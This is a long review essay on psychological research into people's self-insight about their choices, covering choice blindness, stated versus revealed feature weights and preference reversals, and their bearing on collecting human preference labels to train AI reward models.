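Participants may notice that something is wrong but keep quiet, because it is awkward to say that the experimenter handed them the wrong photograph and easier to assume that they pointed carelessly. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation.

In those interviews, the researchers first asked what people thought of the experiment, then whether anything had seemed odd. Finally, they described the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the suspect photographs. Counting every possible detection, including those from people who also picked out photographs that had never been swapped, raised the total from 13 percent to at most 26 percent. The opening questions alone would have added only one detection.

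Estimates of awareness depend heavily on how the researcher asks. This is the central complaint in Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a review of claims that people make decisions under influences they don't know about. By their criteria, a fair test of awareness should come as soon as possible after the decision, concern the information that actually drove it, give people good cues for remembering and avoid pressures that would distort their answers. Uhlmann summarises the argument in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*: better measures of awareness find more of it. The word-pair study fits this pattern. Almost nobody mentioned the pairs spontaneously, but when asked directly, about a third of students said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these students were truly aware, since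 for some words more people claimed an influence than the pairs could have affected.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures weaken the evidence for unconscious influence, but think that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence remains. The experiment with swapped photographs supports them to some extent. Reluctance to object can explain why someone who noticed the swap would stay silent, but it doesn't easily explain why they would praise the dark hair of a woman they hadn't chosen. The participants' reactions afterwards also suggest that many had been fooled. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 percent thought they would have spotted such a swap, and many were surprised or even disbelieving when they learned it had happened.

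In a later thesis on choice blindness, Vogel found that people missed false feedback about their choices even when told to look for it. Johansson and colleagues had been sure that most people would spot the swaps immediately if told to watch for them.

Careful questioning seems to help more than a warning. In 2013, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but an expert interviewer guided participants in describing some of their choices. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, they put the share of swaps that people miss under Johansson's method at 79.6 percent. With guidance, participants detected 80 percent of swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

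The improvement may come from better memory. Participants only have to remember which face they picked to catch a swap, and describing a choice for several minutes should make it easier to remember. They could remember the face perfectly and still be wrong about what attracted them to it. Someone who misses a swap may once have known their reasons but since forgotten the face. Choice blindness experiments measure memory for the chosen option more directly than knowledge of how much each feature mattered.

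### Swapped AI responses

Wu applied the method to annotation, in which people compare AI outputs to provide training data. Fifty paid participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each judged 20 pairs of AI responses. For each pair, they read the conversation so far, saw both responses side by side and picked the better one. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice in writing. On four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had picked as better.

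Several details made the swap hard to catch. The justification page appeared after a 0.8-second pause and showed only one response, without its A or B label. Participants couldn't go back to the pair. To notice the swap, they had to compare the text on the screen with their memory of two short, unfamiliar passages about a subject they probably had no stake in.

Participants explicitly objected on only 18 of the 200 swap trials (four per person), so 91 percent of the swaps went undetected by this measure. Eleven of the 50 participants objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so 40 percent showed some awareness of the manipulation. Those nine may have noticed a swap during the task without saying so.

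Wu also checked which response each justification matched.

| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the displayed response was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When they were shown the rejected response instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate and cited a detail that appeared only there. More often, the justification matched the response the person had really chosen. This happened in 62 percent of the 111 undetected trials where the justification could be matched to one of the responses. These participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Their justifications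 show that they remembered something about their choice, but not that the quality they mentioned had decided it.

The 91 percent figure also depends on a strict definition of detection. Wu counted a swap as detected only if participants said that the displayed response wasn't the one they had selected, not if they just criticised it. AI models coded the justifications and agreed perfectly on which ones contained an explicit objection, but this doesn't show what the other participants had noticed. Wu cites a 2025 study that measured people's pupils and suggests that some register a swap without reporting it, but argues that this makes no difference to a developer, who collects clicks rather than pupil measurements.

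Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. Annotators face many close calls in their ordinary work, so the experiment is realistic in that respect, but it provides less evidence about cases where one response is clearly better.

Wu fears that unstable preferences could damage AI systems without developers noticing. To measure the possible damage, Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels in the data used to train two reward models, which learn to score responses from people's choices. The average gap in score between better and worse responses halved when about 16 percent of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one. The usual accuracy test showed little sign of the problem at first, with the smaller model's accuracy falling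 by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed.

That is a good reason to check training data more carefully, but the annotator experiment doesn't show that people reverse labels at anything like these rates. Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, which ordinary annotation platforms don't do, so the original clicks still recorded what participants preferred at the time. The problem is greater for developers who learn from annotators' explanations of their choices. In Wu's task, 42 justifications described the wrong response and 71 were too vague to use. Keeping both responses on the screen while people explain their choices, as Wu says professional platforms often do, would at least mean they don't have to rely on memory.

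## Stated weights compared with weights recovered from choices

Researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to someone from a long series of choices, though not from a single one. Psychologists call this method policy capturing because it uses a formula to model a person's "policy", the way they combine features. The researcher picks the features and their levels, then builds options in which the features vary independently. If every large flat in the experiment were also expensive, the researcher couldn't tell whether someone who chose large flats valued space or didn't care about rent. Each participant rates or chooses among many options, and a program finds the weights that best fit that person's answers. The researcher then asks the participant how much each feature counted and compares the two sets of weights.

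Suppose a renter sees pairs of flats that differ only in size and picks the larger one 73 percent of the time. In the usual model of choice, with β set to 1, the difference in value between two options equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. The extra space is therefore worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit. The renter also picks a cheaper flat over a larger one 73 percent of the time, so the lower rent is worth 1 unit more than the space, or 2 units. Between a cheaper flat and one closer to work, the renter picks each half the time, so the shorter commute is also worth 2 units. The revealed weights are then 40 percent for rent, 40 for commute and 20 for size. If the renter states weights of 50, 30 and 20, they are right about size but overrate rent and underrate the commute. In real experiments, researchers usually vary all the features at once and estimate the weights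 together, on the same principle.

### The early studies

In 1971 Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the first comparisons of stated and computed weights and reported serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson later cited this conclusion in support of their own. But John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, reexamined the evidence and decided that the conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever had been. They thought several of the discrepancies came from the statistics.

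One problem was how researchers measured a feature's weight. Suppose that improving the rent from its worst to its best level raises someone's rating of a flat by 6 points, and improving the commute in the same way raises it by 3. Based on these effects, rent has two thirds of the weight and the commute one third. Some researchers instead measured how much of the variation in the ratings each feature explained. That measure depends on the squares of the effects, 36 and 9, so rent gets 80 percent of the weight and the commute 20. Someone who says "two thirds and one third" describes the effects correctly, but would seem to exaggerate the importance of the commute if researchers used explained variation.

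In a 1969 study, two stockbrokers evaluated companies described by 11 facts. John and Edwards report that the brokers' stated weights agreed closely with the sizes of the facts' effects on their evaluations, while weights based on explained variation were more extreme. In 1976 Brehmer and Qvarnström tested what people mean by a weight. They told participants the true ratio between the weights of two features and looked at how participants then used those features. People treated a weight as the amount by which a judgement should change when the feature changes, not as a share of variation.

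Another problem is that regression weights can be unreliable when features are correlated. In one experiment that John and Edwards describe, people predicted students' academic performance from four test scores, some of which correlated with each other at 0.78. Each score on its own correlated with performance at between 0.42 and 0.53, yet the regression formula gave them weights of 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40. Participants stated much more even weights. Judged against the formula, they were badly wrong about the second score, but the regression could not reliably separate the effects of scores that rose and fell together. The same problem can occur when a regression estimates the weights behind a person's own judgements.

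Some discrepancies remain even with better statistics. In a 1972 study that used effect sizes, the correlation between stockbrokers' average stated and revealed weights was only 0.34, compared with 0.79 for business students. Slovic, who led the study, suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate shares, whereas the brokers did it more or less automatically. Job-seekers showed a similar pattern. Stated weights predicted inexperienced applicants' ratings of jobs better than a regression did (correlations of 0.67 and 0.41), but the regression was better for experienced applicants (0.80, compared with 0.62 for stated weights).

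Newer evidence doesn't show that people lose track of their weights as they gain experience, but it doesn't show that experience helps either. Cash and Oppenheimer mention another of their studies, in which parents of high-school-aged children knew no more about their own weights when comparing schools than a general sample did. A decline with experience would be worrying, because experts are often the people whose judgement we most want to copy.

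The number of features probably also affects how well stated weights match people's judgements. In 1975 Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking for weights and found little difference between them. When people judged applicants for financial aid on three features, formulas using stated weights explained 88 to 95 percent as much of the variation in their judgements as the best-fitting formula did. When they judged applicants for graduate school on seven features, the figure fell to between 68 and 79 percent. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the extra features may not be the whole explanation.

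### Recognising one's own policy

People may know how they decide but struggle to express it as percentages. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) showed participants a set of policies recovered from different people's judgements and asked them to find their own, an approach they had first used in 1989. Participants often could, which suggests that some of the poor results in earlier studies came from asking people for numbers.

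Recognizing one's own policy is easier than stating its weights, however. A renter who knows only that they ignore parking could pick out their policy if it were the only one with a parking weight near zero, even if they had no idea whether rent counted twice or five times as much as the commute. An AI developer who needs the actual weights for a reward function would learn less from this renter than the successful recognition suggests.

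Doctors' results were less encouraging. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a study in which 32 British family doctors saw sets of policies describing their own and their colleagues' prescribing. The doctors were no better at recognising policies they had stated themselves than policies derived statistically from their decisions. In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding on a prescription. What they looked at matched the influence they said each piece of information had, but not the influence measured from their decisions. A doctor might always check a fact that rarely changes the prescription, and sincerely report that it matters. Stated weights may therefore sometimes describe what people pay attention to rather than what changes their decisions.

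Comparing the two kinds of weight also assumes that the weights recovered from choices are the correct ones. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the statistician and the person are both trying to reconstruct the original process, and that either can fail. He illustrates this with a formula that used seven facts to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When he and his colleagues analysed the formula's predictions as they would human judgements, they detected only five of the seven facts. If a person had correctly reported using all seven, the usual test would have counted two of them as mistakes.

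The model may also represent the wrong kind of process. Rakow and his colleagues showed mental health practitioners descriptions of several ways of deciding. Many identified with descriptions in which a single piece of information could settle the decision or determine what they looked at next. People who decide this way have to misdescribe how they do it if a researcher asks them to divide 100 points among a fixed list of features.

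### A hundred choices between homes or films

Later researchers could account for differences in how people choose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to make 100 choices, each between two options described in a table of nine features. Participants had to wait seven seconds before making each choice. Two of the experiments used imaginary rental homes, with features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third used real films, with features such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

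Afterwards participants rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones they had considered and named the one they had used most. They also said which levels of each feature they preferred. Finally, they read descriptions of three shortcuts and said how well each described what they had done:

- choosing by a single feature
- giving every feature they considered equal weight
- counting which option was better on each feature, ignoring by how much

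A participant could combine some of these or use none of them, which gave six possible methods. For each person, the researchers calculated how well each method explained the 100 choices, then averaged the weights from all six, giving more influence to the more probable methods. Across the studies, the full weighted sum best described only 40 percent of participants, although the older studies had assumed that it described everyone.

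For each person, Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the nine stated and nine revealed weights. The averages were as follows.

| Average correlation per person | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Excluding people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Using only each person's three most heavily weighted features | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

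About half the participants in the home experiments chose by a single feature, compared with 15 percent in the film experiment. Someone who chooses by kitchen quality alone can get a perfect score just by saying "kitchen quality", and most such people did. The second row leaves these people out, and its averages are only slightly lower. The third row shows that people not only knew which features they had ignored but could also tell apart the features they had used most, although less well for films.

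Simple strategies therefore don't fully explain the correlations. The correlations may still be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded about a fifth of the people they recruited. Most exclusions were for standard reasons, such as failing comprehension questions, but one reason was giving incoherent answers about which levels of a feature they preferred. A developer who asks people about individual features will also get some incoherent answers, and may not be able to exclude everyone who gives them.

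The instructions also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. This may have helped them report it accurately, since Morris and colleagues think it plausible that this kind of attention helps make a choice process reportable. Most people don't watch how they choose when they compare flats or chatbot answers. The study didn't include a version without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

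People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported whether they had used each of the three shortcuts, two to three times the one in six expected by chance. The method matters because the same weights can lead to different choices. A renter who compares the actual rents will take a much cheaper flat over one that is slightly better on two less important features. A renter who only counts how many of the three features are better in each flat will take the other one.

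The researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, including the instruction to pay attention, and asked them to predict the results. Their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, much lower than the actual result, and senior faculty predicted 0.32. Only three people predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. The group predicted almost exactly how many participants would name their full method (36 percent), so they underestimated how well people know their weights but not self-knowledge in general.

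### What observers could infer

Participants might have inferred their weights from remembering their choices, as an observer could, or from common sense about what people want from a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each new participant all 100 choices made by one earlier participant. These observers then answered the same questions about that person and, unlike the original participants, received a bonus for accuracy.

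The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the original participants'. The original participants were also 24 to 35 percent more likely to name the correct method. They therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test of knowing more about their own choices than outsiders could infer.

It is less certain whether people knew their weights by introspection. Someone may know from past experience that they hate small homes, and report a high weight for size without having observed their own thinking while choosing. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain people's whole advantage over observers, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the other person in age, race and similar characteristics. The second result is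 weak evidence, since people of the same age and race can feel very differently about small homes.

For a survey or an AI system, how people know what they care about matters less than whether they are right. A flat-hunter who says "size matters most to me" gives useful information whether they noticed it while choosing or learned it years ago in a tiny flat. The observers' results suggest that asking people can also reveal something that a human studying their choices would miss. A statistical model can do better than such an observer, but it needs many choices from each person. Simulations showed that the experiment needed as many as 100 choices per person to measure individual weights and methods accurately.

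Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine pairs of weights. The quality of the model's fit, the method people used and their understanding of the questions together explained no more than about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also tested attention, reasoning ability, experience and people's own ratings of how introspective they were, but none reliably predicted accuracy. A developer therefore can't identify whose answers are most trustworthy by asking who feels self-aware. It would be safer to check each person's answers against some of their choices.

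### Fewer choices, noisier weights

The correlation of about 0.54 that Cash and Oppenheimer found for homes is not directly comparable to 0.80, because the two studies calculated different kinds of correlation. Cash and Oppenheimer took one feature at a time and tested whether the people who gave it a higher stated weight also gave it a higher revealed weight. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and tested whether the features that person rated highly were the ones that drove their choices.

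Suppose that one renter's revealed weights for rent, commute and size are 60, 30 and 10 percent, and another's are 50, 30 and 20. Both state 55, 30 and 15. The correlation within each person is above 0.99, because both know that rent comes first and size last. But their answers give no clue that the first cares more about rent and the second more about size. If most people have similar priorities, correlations within each person can be high even though nobody knows how they differ from anyone else. The comparison across people is the harder test in this respect, and it is the relevant one for a developer who wants to personalise a system. (Morris and colleagues' observers also knew what people typically want, so their poorer results suggest that participants knew something about themselves beyond the typical pattern.)

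The lower figure also reflects a less precise measurement. Cash and Oppenheimer used only 14 choices because they worried that the hundred or more in many earlier studies tired people out and led them to rely on simple rules. To get individual weights from so few choices, their program combined each person's answers with the pattern in the whole sample. This makes the estimates more stable but pulls unusual people's weights towards the average. Across all their studies, no revealed weight exceeded about 70 percent, although some participants said they had given one feature more than that.

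Their formula adds another distortion because it starts from the gap in value between a feature's best and worst levels. If someone doesn't care about lot size, all five sizes should have the same value, but estimation errors will make one come out highest and another lowest. The gap can't be negative, so lot size gets some weight anyway, and the other features get less. A person who correctly says "lot size didn't matter" can therefore look slightly wrong.

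The noise is clear when the weights are used to predict choices. Weights revealed in the first session matched 92.9 percent of the choices used to estimate them, but only 83.6 percent of the choices made a day or two later. Stated weights matched 82.5 percent of the first set and 81.5 percent of the second. The revealed weights' advantage shrank to about two points on the new choices because much of it had come from fitting peculiarities of the first 14. This suggests that someone building a reward function could use people's statements as a first estimate and then correct it using their choices.

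Measurement error lowers a correlation even when the underlying match is perfect. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With the retest correlations for stated and revealed weights as the reliabilities, the estimated true correlation is 0.54/√(0.76 × 0.47), or about 0.90.

That estimate is probably too high, because it treats all the inconsistency in people's choices as noise. Replacing 0.47 with 0.75, Cash and Oppenheimer's estimate for people who chose consistently, gives about 0.72. The higher estimate is fairer to a renter who knows their own priorities but sometimes misreads the table, but inconsistency should count against people if we want to know whether their statements describe what they actually do. Neither calculation is exact, since real overnight changes in people's weights would also lower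 the retest correlations.

The same limits appeared when Cash and Oppenheimer measured the distance between each person's stated and recovered weights, where 0 would be a perfect match. Average distances were 0.42 to 0.46 for simulated people who chose at random, 0.31 to 0.37 for real people, and 0.27 to 0.33 for simulated people with perfect self-insight. The last two ranges overlapped. With 14 choices, the method can show that people as a group know a good deal about their weights, but it is much less reliable for identifying which individuals do.

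Correlations for jobs, colleges and dating partners were about 0.5, similar to those for homes. The experiment described partners by six listed facts, such as education and political affiliation, so it couldn't test whether people know how much a smile or a voice affects them.

For songs, the average correlation was lower, at 0.39. The features included how acoustic and how danceable a song was, and most listeners probably don't choose music by comparing such scores. When people chose a song other than their favourite, the favourite scored an average of 26.7 points higher than the chosen song on a 100-point enjoyment scale. This gap was about 4 points larger for people whose stated and revealed weights were one standard deviation further apart. Knowing one's weights may therefore help a little, but most of the gap had other causes, perhaps because a list of six features leaves out most of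 what makes a song enjoyable.

### A contrary result for food

*What You Bring to the Table*, a recent undergraduate thesis (Farber, 2026), found contrary evidence. In it, 471 students and paid online participants made 27 choices between two foods that varied in nine nutritional and sensory features, and also ranked the features explicitly. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the feature that carried the most weight in their choices. Random guessing would give 11.1 percent, and with 471 people, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

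This could just be noise, since twenty-seven choices between two foods aren't many for estimating nine weights. To get a rough idea of how likely that is, we can imagine people who know their most important feature perfectly, and count how often each feature favours the food they choose. A feature with no influence will favour the chosen food about half the time. We want to know how often one of the other eight features will overtake the important one by luck.

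| How often the most important feature favours the chosen food | Chance that it comes out on top after 27 choices |
|---|---|
| 75% | 87% |
| 65% | 55% |
| 55% | 22% |
| 51% | 13% |

These figures assume that the other eight features have no influence and vary independently. If each of them favours the chosen food 55 percent of the time, the chance in the second row falls from 55 to 37 percent, which is still almost three times the 12.9 percent Farber found. So noise could account for a match of 40 or 50 percent among people with perfect self-insight, but it can explain Farber's rate only if even the most important feature had almost no influence on people's choices.

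Farber couldn't classify 53.8 percent of participants as using any systematic strategy. Some may have clicked carelessly, while others may have judged each food as a whole or combined features in ways that separate weights can't describe. If the main feature these people named matched the one recovered from their choices at the chance rate, the other 46.2 percent matched only about 15 percent of the time, even though their main feature should have been easiest to detect. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most people who relied on one feature could name it.

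A result this close to chance is also lower than one would expect from people with no introspection. If most people choose tasty food, their rankings should match their choices fairly often just because everyone knows that taste matters. The two tasks may have measured different things. If participants ranked the features by their importance in food generally, they may have put one first that varied little among the foods on offer. The analysis could also have mistaken one nutritional feature for another, since a preference for less sugar and a preference for fewer calories will often favour the same food. Or people may be poor judges of why they eat what they eat, and rank health highly while choosing for flavour.

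The thesis is a reason not to extend the findings on homes to every kind of choice, but we can't tell from a single chance-level result which of these explanations is right. Repeating the study with 100 choices per person, and asking people what mattered in those particular choices, would distinguish poor self-insight from poor measurement much better.

### How a list of features helps

All these experiments gave participants the features in advance. The table had a row for traffic, and the questions afterwards included traffic again, so people didn't have to notice that a flat was noisy, realise that the noise bothered them and remember to mention it. High correlations under these conditions show that people can judge how much the listed features counted, but not that they could have come up with those features themselves.

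Asking people about a list of features also can't reveal mistakes about influences that aren't on the list, such as position, which swayed the shoppers in the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and features so that position couldn't be mistaken for a preference, and excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80 percent of the time. The exclusion was sensible for measuring weights, but it removed the people most obviously affected by position. Someone can therefore report their weights for size and traffic accurately and still not know that the order of the options affected their choice.

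Tables may create some of the self-knowledge that the experiments measure. When every feature has its own row, it is easy to adopt a rule such as "take the one with the better kitchen" and remember it later. Repeating the choice 100 times encourages such rules, which may be why half of the participants in the home experiments used just one feature. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have made people more aware of how they chose, and that features may be harder to report when they aren't spelled out. People in their study who used more complicated strategies also showed good self-knowledge, so simple rules can't fully explain the results. But someone reading two chatbot answers has no table listing their tone and accuracy, and has to judge those qualities before they can say how much each one mattered.

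## How wording, comparison and repetition change the answers

Many psychologists doubt that a person has a weight for each feature and that a good question will bring it out, although researchers who compare stated with revealed weights usually assume both. When two questions that should have the same answer get different ones, it is hard to tell which answer gave the person's real weight, or whether the person had one.

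### Found or built

According to the preference construction view, people often form a preference while answering a question, and the question shapes the result. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares this to an old story about a baseball umpire who says that pitches aren't anything until he calls them. He applies the idea to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery, rather than to every taste. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a 2006 book with the same title, suggest that people may use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

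His argument relies on procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking people what they prefer should produce the same ranking of the options. Preferences often violate this principle, unlike the weights of physical objects. If one stone is heavier than another on a pan balance, it will also be heavier on a sliding scale.

The marketing researcher Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that the question often influences the answer. But he argues that much of the evidence for constructed preferences reflects only people's difficulty in judging absolute levels and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. Someone offered a soft, a medium and a firm pillow may pick the medium one because it is in the middle, even if only a firm one would suit their neck. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, Simonson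 also thinks that researchers have exaggerated the role of construction by using less realistic methods that are likely to produce it, and that "inherent" preferences are common, even if some are dormant.

A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), calls the idea of an inherent preference unclear and points out that constructed preferences can be stable. A person who builds a preference from the same materials each time should get much the same result. The reply adds that context can change how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it.

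So the two sides disagree less about the experiments than about what to do next. If Simonson is right about the pillow, it is best to let the person try sleeping on it. If the person has no preference yet to discover, a question can at best help them reach a view they can defend. Slovic describes how he and two colleagues proposed this kind of help for surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. They recommended that survey designers go through the features systematically, acting as architects of people's values instead of archaeologists. On that view, feature queries are useful even where no weights existed beforehand, but nobody should treat the answers as a neutral record of what people already valued.

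### Choosing, matching and pricing

In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic used two road safety programmes to test procedure invariance, the principle that people's preferences should not depend on how they are asked. Programme X would limit casualties to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would limit them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67 percent took X. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers to this task, called matching, imply which programme they should choose. For instance, someone who writes $30 million as the cost of X should prefer Y when X costs $55 million. Only 4 percent of the choices inferred in this way favoured X.

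X costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, which is about $614,000 per casualty prevented. Two thirds of the people asked to choose picked X, as if preventing a casualty was worth at least that much, while nearly all the matching answers implied a lower figure. Tversky and his colleagues found the same pattern in other problems. They called it the prominence effect, meaning that people give the more important feature more weight when choosing than when matching.

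They suggested that choosing encourages people to take whichever option is better on the most important feature, a rule that is easy to apply and to justify. Slovic had seen signs of this in 1975. He asked people to adjust pairs of options, such as typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until both were equally good. When the same people later had to choose between the two, they tended to take the one that was better on the feature they considered more important, rather than picking at random as one might expect if the options really were equal.

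Fischer and Hawkins, in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), found that people favoured the option that was better on the main feature more often when they chose between options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they adjusted one option to make it as good as the other (matching) or gave a value in money. Ratings gave results in between.

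This makes it harder to judge people's self-insight by their choices. Trade-off questions are a form of matching, whereas AI developers mostly collect choices. A renter might say that a ten-minute shorter commute is worth £60 a month, then keep choosing flats that cost £100 a month more to save the same ten minutes. A researcher could record this as poor self-insight, even though the renter answered both questions sincerely and choosing gave the commute extra weight.

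The units people answer in also affect how much weight they give each feature. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) describes an experiment in which people predicted the 1987 market value of 12 large companies from their 1986 market value in dollars and their rank by profits. Half predicted a dollar figure and half predicted a rank. The 1986 value had twice as much relative weight for those who answered in dollars. Tversky calls this compatibility, meaning that a feature counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. The weights shifted even though people were making predictions, not expressing their values.

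In the best-known example involving preferences, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers at a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average, and about equal numbers of people chose each. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87 percent then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Prices are in money, so the large prize weighs more heavily when people set a price than when they choose. Slovic reports that these reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when researchers replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The drop fits this explanation but leaves many reversals unexplained.

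Slovic reports that several economists tried to eliminate the effect, but mostly failed, even with larger stakes and clearer instructions. Two teams did eliminate it in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That supports the idea that people can learn to be consistent, but survey respondents and annotators rarely get repetition, feedback or penalties. The effect also occurs outside gambling. In another study, 41 percent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

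These shifts may not be changes in weights. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people either to rate the attractiveness of gambles or to say what they would pay for them, and the ranking of the gambles again depended on the question. The data did not fit Tversky and his colleagues' theory that the question changes the weights. A theory that the question changes the process of judgement fit better. If that theory is right, a developer who learns weights from prices can't convert them into the weights behind choices by applying a fixed correction to each feature.

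### Features that are hard to judge alone

The experiments above varied the type of answer people gave. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews studies that kept it the same but varied whether people saw the options together. In one study, people imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY and said what salary they would pay. Some saw both candidates and others saw only one. The candidates' grades were on a five-point scale.

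| Candidate | KY programs written | Grade average | Salary when seen together | Salary when seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 70 | 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| S | 10 | 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

People valued S $5,900 more than J when they saw each candidate alone, but valued J $2,000 more when they saw the two together. Hsee and colleagues explain this by evaluability, or how easy it is to judge a level of a feature by itself. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent grade, but have little idea whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate who has written ten.

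An employer in this study could sincerely say that experience matters more than grades. A researcher who inferred the employer's weights from judgements of one candidate at a time would conclude that the employer was wrong, while a researcher who inferred them from comparisons between two candidates might agree with the employer. The same problem could arise when one annotator scores chatbot answers one at a time and another compares them side by side.

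We can sometimes tell that the judgement people make when they see an option alone is the mistaken one. In Hsee (1998), one set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favourably, even though the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and its owner can throw the broken pieces away. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. Hsee (1996) used two second-hand music dictionaries, one like new with 10,000 entries and the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The torn cover makes the larger dictionary less appealing when people see it alone, but matters less once they can see that it has twice as many entries.

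In other cases it is less obvious which judgement to trust. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes examples gathered by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In one, a candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, while another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to rate the second candidate higher when they consider each alone, but prefer the first when they compare the two. Comparison makes the jobs figures meaningful, but it may also make the conviction seem minor. Similarly, people shopping for speakers may pay extra for a difference in sound quality that they can hear in the shop but would never notice at home with only one pair.

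Some of the reversals with gambles may also come from comparison, because people usually choose between two gambles but price them one at a time. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated the effect of comparison from the effect of choosing versus pricing. People preferred the riskier gambles when they saw each one alone and the safer ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or setting prices.

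People may also judge a difficult feature by an easier one. In *The Construction of Preferences for Crux and Sentinel Product Attributes*, MacDonald, Gonzalez and Papalambros (2007) call an important but hard-to-judge feature a "crux". A "sentinel" is an easily judged feature that people associate with the crux. They studied the idea with paper towels. A shopper who can't test how absorbent a towel is might go by its quilted surface, and truthfully say that quilting matters. If the packet stated the absorbency, the same shopper might not care about quilting. Whether people say a feature matters can therefore depend on which other features they know about, even if their underlying wants stay the same.

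### Ranges and lists

Evaluability also helps to explain why the range of a feature affects some judgements and not others. Hsee and colleagues give the example of the GMAT, a business school admissions test. Applicants with scores of 610 and 590 should seem further apart to someone who believes that scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800. But Hsee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Beattie and Baron in which changing the range altered only judgements of unfamiliar things. People who already know what a good score is can ignore the range they are shown.

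Importance ratings hardly change when a feature's range changes. In the earlier example, a renter's weight for rent should rise from 20 to 71 percent when rents vary more widely. If the renter adjusted only as much as people did in Fischer's comparison, the weight would rise to about 26 percent with direct ratings and 52 percent with swing weights. Someone who has rented for years may be thinking of rents in general.

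The way a list divides up the features can also change the weights, so whoever writes the list can influence the result without intending to. In 1988 Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt found that splitting a feature into more detailed parts increased the total weight people gave it. For example, someone who spreads 100 points evenly over rent, commute and size gives the commute 33. If the list replaces the commute with time on the train and the walk to the station, those two get 50 between them. Real respondents presumably don't spread their points so evenly, but in the earlier example of two flats, moving just ten points from rent to commute changed which flat came out ahead.

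One precaution is to show people a feature's possible levels before asking about it. Carlson and Bond (2006) found that this limits how much context influences reported preferences, and that having people list the levels themselves first gave similar results. This would help most with features like the number of KY programs. It wouldn't prevent the splitting effect, since someone who knows every level of a feature can still give it more points when it appears twice.

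### What happens when people give reasons

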